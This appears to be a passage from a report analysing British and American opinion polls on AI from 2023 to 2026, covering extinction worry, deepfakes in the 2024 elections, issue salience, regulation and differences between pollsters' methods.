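The rise for impersonation clearly exceeds the margin of error, which is about 5.7 points for a change between two polls of this size. The rises for journalism and college admissions are borderline, and the small rise for propaganda could easily be chance. By March, at least half of Americans also rejected using AI to assist judges with verdicts, to monitor citizens for signs of dissent, or to re-create the voices and personalities of the dead.

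Disapproval of impersonation probably did grow between the two polls, while concern about extinction was falling. The March sample was not simply more hostile to AI in general, since acceptance of everyday uses held steady or rose slightly. For example, 56% thought it at least sometimes acceptable to use AI to write an email to a colleague, up from 52%, and 58% accepted its use for matching people on dating apps, compared with 59%. There is no comparable evidence for political propaganda, the use closest to elections.

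### Deepfakes and the British election

On 31 May 2024, five weeks before Britain's general election, YouGov asked 4,726 adults how much impact deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have on the vote. YouGov (2024) recorded 14%, 35%, 22%, 4% and 24% for the five possible answers. If the answers ran from the greatest impact to none, with "don't know" last, as is usual for such questions, 49% expected a substantial impact and 26% expected little or none. This order is an assumption, but 24% would be a plausible share of "don't know" answers about something so new.

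Even on that reading, the result measures what people expected to happen to the election. Someone could expect a large impact without being worried, or be alarmed by a single fake they thought would change few votes.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, used YouGov's regular political survey to question four samples of 2,000 people between 19 June and 11 July, three before the election and one after it. Ofcom's *UK General Election news and opinion-formation survey 2024* (2024) found that 57% were quite or very concerned about the impact of deepfakes during the campaign. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a study of public exposure to deepfakes, reports that 67% were concerned about AI-generated misinformation in another YouGov survey that year.

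Many people were concerned about deepfakes without being sure they had come across one. In Ofcom's survey, 27% thought they had come across one in the past week, while 46% didn't know whether they had. Only 21% were confident that they could spot one. Ofcom told respondents that a deepfake could be any audio, image, video or text created with AI tools, so some of the 27% may have counted ordinary AI-written text that deceived nobody.

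Ofcom found minimal differences between the four waves, including the one after the vote, although UKTN's *Did AI deepfakes actually impact the general election?* (2024) reported fewer deepfakes than politicians and the media had expected. A week may have been too short for that news to reach most people. People may also have been worried about what deepfakes could do in any election, in which case one campaign with fewer than expected would not have removed their concern.

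### Worry and salience

None of these polls shows AI's salience, which is pollsters' term for how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting or affects their vote. People can sincerely say that deepfakes concern them and still never think about deepfakes when they choose a candidate.

The share of people who call an issue important can be much larger than the share who name it as their most important. In the last days of the American campaign, on 26–29 October, The Economist/YouGov (2024) asked 1,587 citizens how important each of 15 issues was to them, and then which was the most important. Foreign policy was important to 87%, but only 1% named it as their most important issue. Inflation came first, with 24%, followed by immigration (13%) and jobs and the economy (11%).

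AI was not among the 15 issues. It was also missing from the list of 20 in YouGov's *Harris-Trump Issue Handling* (2024), a poll of 1,077 citizens on 31 October and 1 November. Respondents most often chose the economy (21%) and inflation (19%) as the most important issue. Foreign trade and the war in Ukraine were on the list, but each rounded to 0%.

The omission suggests that YouGov didn't regard AI as a major election issue, but it doesn't show how much voters cared about it. Neither list had an "other" answer, so people who cared most about AI had to choose something else. Someone worried about deepfakes might have chosen democracy, which 13% named as their top issue in the longer list, and someone worried about automation might have chosen jobs. The polls therefore show only that inflation and the economy led among the issues offered.

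It is unclear whether YouGov's 2024 lists of important issues in Britain included AI. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the government's statistics agency, runs a separate survey in which people can select several issues facing the country. According to ONS (2026), people most often chose the cost of living, the National Health Service and the economy from October 2022 to June 2026. In June 2024, 31% chose employment, and some of them may have had AI in mind.

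## What other pollsters found

Almost every poll described so far drew on YouGov's panel. Pollsters who recruit people differently got broadly similar results on regulation and the elections, but they disagree about whether worry fell between 2023 and 2024.

### Opt-in panels and random samples

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, surveys a probability-based panel. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) write in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that random recruitment gives nearly all American adults a chance of selection. Pew interviews some members by telephone, so it can include people who don't use the internet.

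In August 2024 Pew asked 5,410 adults two questions that nearly match ones YouGov had asked in March. According to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same study, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Early in 2026, Pew and Quinnipiac University both asked whether AI's impact on society would be positive or negative, and both offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's results from 5,119 adults. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers instead of using a panel, and they questioned 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

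| Result | YouGov | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 65% | 62% (Pew) |
| Little or no confidence in companies, 2024 | 61% | 59% (Pew) |
| Expect a negative impact on society, early 2026 | 47% | 40% (Pew) |
| Expect a positive impact on society, early 2026 | 16% | 16% (Pew) |
| Want more regulation, or say government does too little, among people with an opinion, spring 2026 | 85% | 85% (Quinnipiac) |

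The 7-point gap in the third row is probably too large to be chance, but Pew asked about the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 42% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next decade to be negative. The match in the last row is partly luck, because the two questions differ.

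YouGov's polls show about as much worry about AI as Pew's, or slightly more. If members of YouGov's opt-in panel were keener on technology than other Americans, its polls should show less. The comparison covers only a few questions, but it gives no sign that the panel understates worry.

### Did worry fall between 2023 and 2024?

Pew Research Center has the longest American series, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The results below are from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

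| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and has hardly changed since. The difference between 2023 and 2024 is well within the margin of error. YouGov first asked its extinction question in April 2023, so its polls don't cover the period before ChatGPT and may have missed much of the rise.

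Pew's question is not very sensitive to changes in how worried people are, because it asks them to compare their concern with their excitement. Someone who was much more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become considerably less concerned by 2024 and still given the same answer.

Gallup polls Americans on AI with Bentley University. In its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, and Gallup describes attitudes as improving over those two years. The drop resembles the one in YouGov's extinction series, although Gallup asked about harm in general.

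Public First, a British polling and policy research company, found a change in the opposite direction. It polled 2,052 American adults on 8–19 March 2023 for *What does the public think about AI?* (2023). When it repeated some of the questions for a report in May 2024, Americans were about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions about AI than a year before. This is a relative increase, so if 20% had chosen an emotion in 2023, about 24% would have chosen it in 2024. In Britain, where Public First had polled 2,003 adults in March 2023, negative emotions rose by a similar proportion. The share of Britons who thought AI was developing faster than they expected rose from 38% to 54%.

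The dates may explain part of the disagreement. Public First polled in early March 2023, before the open letter calling for a pause appeared later that month, and YouGov first polled just after it. If worry jumped that spring and then partly subsided, it could have been lower in 2024 than in April 2023 but still higher than in early March. Pew's figures fit this too, since its 2023 survey came months after the letter. But no pollster asked the same question often enough to confirm it, and Dreksler and colleagues, reviewing the research in January 2025, found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing.

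Public First's figures on extinction are less useful for measuring change. In 2023, 19% of Americans saw at least a 10% chance that "an advanced AI" would cause human extinction within 100 years. In 2024, 22% put the chance above 10%, but the question was now about "a superintelligence", meaning an AI much more intelligent than any human. In Britain the figure rose from 21% to 24%. A 3-point rise in both countries is less likely to be chance than a rise in one, but the wording changed in both surveys. The 2023 reports also give higher figures, 26% for the United States and 27% for Britain, which leave out people without an opinion. Comparing those with the 2024 figures would show a fall instead of a rise.

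### Extinction, with and without prompting

The share of people who seem worried about extinction depends heavily on the question. In Public First's American poll of March 2023, 56% were worried about AI when they saw it in a list of dangers for the next 50 years, 28% saw a real risk that AI would cause a breakdown of civilisation in that time, and 19% gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between panels can't explain the range.

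Vague questions tend to produce the highest figures. A 2023 Reuters poll of 4,415 Americans found that 61% saw AI as a risk to humanity, but HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* pointed out that the results don't show which risks people had in mind. Some may have been thinking of lost jobs. YouGov noted that Conjointly, a survey company, got similar results to its own when it used the wording of YouGov's extinction question.

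Rethink Priorities asked more specific questions in its American survey of April 2023. It recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and adjusted the results to match the population. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These answers are consistent with the finding that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. They are also compatible with YouGov's 46%, since people can call a remote danger concerning when a pollster brings it up.

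Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults in Britain, recruited through Prolific, between 31 July and 2 August 2024 (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). Without suggesting any answers, it asked them to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

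| Cause of extinction | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 17% | 9% |

Without a list, AI's figure was 9%, about half of YouGov's 17%, while those for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events were higher than YouGov's. Those three were higher partly because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, whereas Elsey and Moss estimate that most of YouGov's respondents picked two. The gap for AI is proportionally wider when measured as a share of all answers. AI made up about 8.5% of answers in YouGov's poll if each person picked two (17 ÷ 200), but only 3% in the 2024 survey if each person gave three (9 ÷ 300).

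More people choose AI when it is on a list, mainly because it is easier to recognise a danger than to think of it. Someone who has never considered extinction from AI may find it plausible when they see it listed beside nuclear war. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people do think of AI but fear looking silly, and that seeing it on a list makes it an acceptable answer. The American survey allows a rough check of this second explanation, because people who hide a belief may still say that others hold it. Respondents' median guess was that 13% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, not far above the 9% who said so themselves. This suggests that few were hiding their views, though their guesses about others may have been poor.

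The two British surveys also used different panels a year apart, and only Rethink Priorities is known to have set a limit of 100 years. Even so, 9% is a better guide than 17% to how many Britons had AI in mind as a cause of extinction before anyone mentioned it.

### Regulation

In August 2024, 58% of Americans told Pew they were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) were more worried about too little regulation. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, presented the two national figures as views on what the government had already done, but Pew had asked what it might do in future.

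Support for a particular kind of regulation varies more between polls. Early in 2023, three pollsters asked Americans about an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Monmouth University found 55% in favour in January, Public First 50% in March and Rethink Priorities 70% in April. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 20 points in a month, so differences in samples or wording must explain much of the gap.

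Public First's 2024 surveys found that most people in the United States and Britain wanted rules for AI, but far fewer would put responsible development ahead of competing with countries such as China. Majorities of Americans wanted companies to label AI-made content (66%), accept legal liability for harm (64%) and disclose details of their models (60%) straight away, but 60% agreed that the government should move cautiously before making new laws. Asked to choose, 43% of Americans wanted their country to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred responsible development even if other countries took the lead. Britons leaned slightly the other way, with 39% choosing the frontier and 43% responsible development.

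The best evidence of a British trend on regulation comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The share of people in their surveys who said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in November 2022 to 72% in November 2024. For surveys of 1,000 people or more, a rise that large is too large to be chance. But the earlier survey took place around the time of ChatGPT's release, so the rise could have happened entirely in 2023.

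### The 2024 elections

About a year before the 2024 presidential election, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 1,017 adults from a probability-based panel. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reports that 58% were concerned that AI would increase the spread of false information during the campaign. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,720 adults between 26 August and 2 September 2024. Its *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports that 57% were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to create and spread fake or misleading information about the candidates.

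The similar percentages don't show that concern held steady, because the questions and scales were different. AP-NORC used yet another question in its next poll on the subject, which it ran in July and August 2024 with USAFacts, a provider of government data. ABC News reported in *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* that about 4 in 10 of the 1,019 adults polled thought AI would make it harder to find accurate information about the election. Another 4 in 10 expected no difference, and 16% thought AI would make it easier.

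Pew found that almost equal shares of Democrats (58%) and Republicans (56%) were highly concerned. Concern varied more by age, with 68% of people aged 65 and over highly concerned, compared with 48% of those under 30. Only 5% of Americans expected people to use AI mostly for good purposes in the campaign, while 39% expected mostly bad ones.

Public First surveyed people in Britain before the Prime Minister called the 2024 general election. It found that 72% were worried about AI-generated content being used to manipulate an election, while 53% were worried about the effect of misinformation on the upcoming general election. Some people therefore seem to have been more worried about AI's effect on elections in general than on the upcoming one.

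Support for banning AI-made political material depends on whether people can choose a milder option. In AP-NORC's 2023 poll, 66% wanted the federal government to ban misleading AI-made images in political adverts. In Public First's 2024 surveys, 57% in both countries wanted an immediate ban on AI-generated content in political campaigns. But when Quinnipiac offered a choice of rules for AI-made images or audio in political adverts in March 2026, 38% chose a complete ban, 45% chose a requirement to disclose their use, and 11% chose no regulation. Many people who support a ban when a pollster asks about it alone would probably be satisfied with a disclosure requirement.

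### Polls that campaigners commissioned

Campaign groups also pay YouGov to run polls. YouGov uses much the same panel and weighting for these as in its own work, but the client has a say in the subject and wording of the questions and can choose which results to publicise. In July 2023 a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, found that 72% favoured slowing down AI development.

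Polls not commissioned by campaigners partly support that figure. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 19% said the pace was about right. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not want anyone to slow it down. In a 2024 Public First poll that mentioned both benefits and risks and offered "around the same pace as now" as an answer, only about a third of Americans wanted to slow development. An advocate, the director of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword to Public First's report and hoped that public support would grow as people used AI more.

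The British poll that ControlAI commissioned in October 2023 found 78% support for a global watchdog, which is not far from the 68% support Public First found for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. The ControlAI poll also found 60% support for a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, but that result has no such match. Only 17% of Britons told Public First that the government should ban new AI research now, and 40% called it a bad idea. People may well oppose a ban on all research while supporting one on the most powerful systems. Still, the treaty question used a phrase that makes the technology sound threatening, and its result would be more convincing if a pollster with no stake in the answer had found the same.

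### Readings from 2025 and 2026

American opinion of AI has become more negative since early 2025 on most questions that pollsters have repeated. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of this rise came from undecided people making up their minds, but even among those with an opinion the share rose from 54% to 62%. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, which is close to the largest change that chance could plausibly produce.

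Quinnipiac has one question that goes back to 2023. In May 2023, 24% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The drop from 2023 to 2025 is within the margin of error, but the rise from 2025 to 2026 is not.

The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. That is well below Quinnipiac's 55%, mainly because Gallup offers a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. The lack of a middle answer also raises Quinnipiac's positive share. In its poll, 34% said that AI does more good than harm, compared with 9% in Gallup's.

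Pew Research Center's main measure of concern rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026, but it changed more within some age groups. The Pew figures below are from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited, under 30 | Pew: same, aged 50–64 | Pew: same, 65 and over | Gallup: more harm than good, aged 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
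| 2023 | 42% | 59% | 61% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 56% | 59% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 52% | 56% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 47% | 59% | 47% |

Pew and Gallup both found young adults slightly less negative about AI in 2024 than in 2023, and much more negative after that. This supports YouGov's finding, based on small groups, that the gap between young and old has closed. It gives less support to the 22-point fall in concern about extinction that YouGov recorded among under-30s between April 2023 and March 2024, since neither pollster found a drop of more than 3 points in that age group.

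Jobs may be part of the reason. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that people born between 1997 and 2008 were the most likely to expect fewer job opportunities (81%), but no more likely than most older generations to be very concerned about AI.
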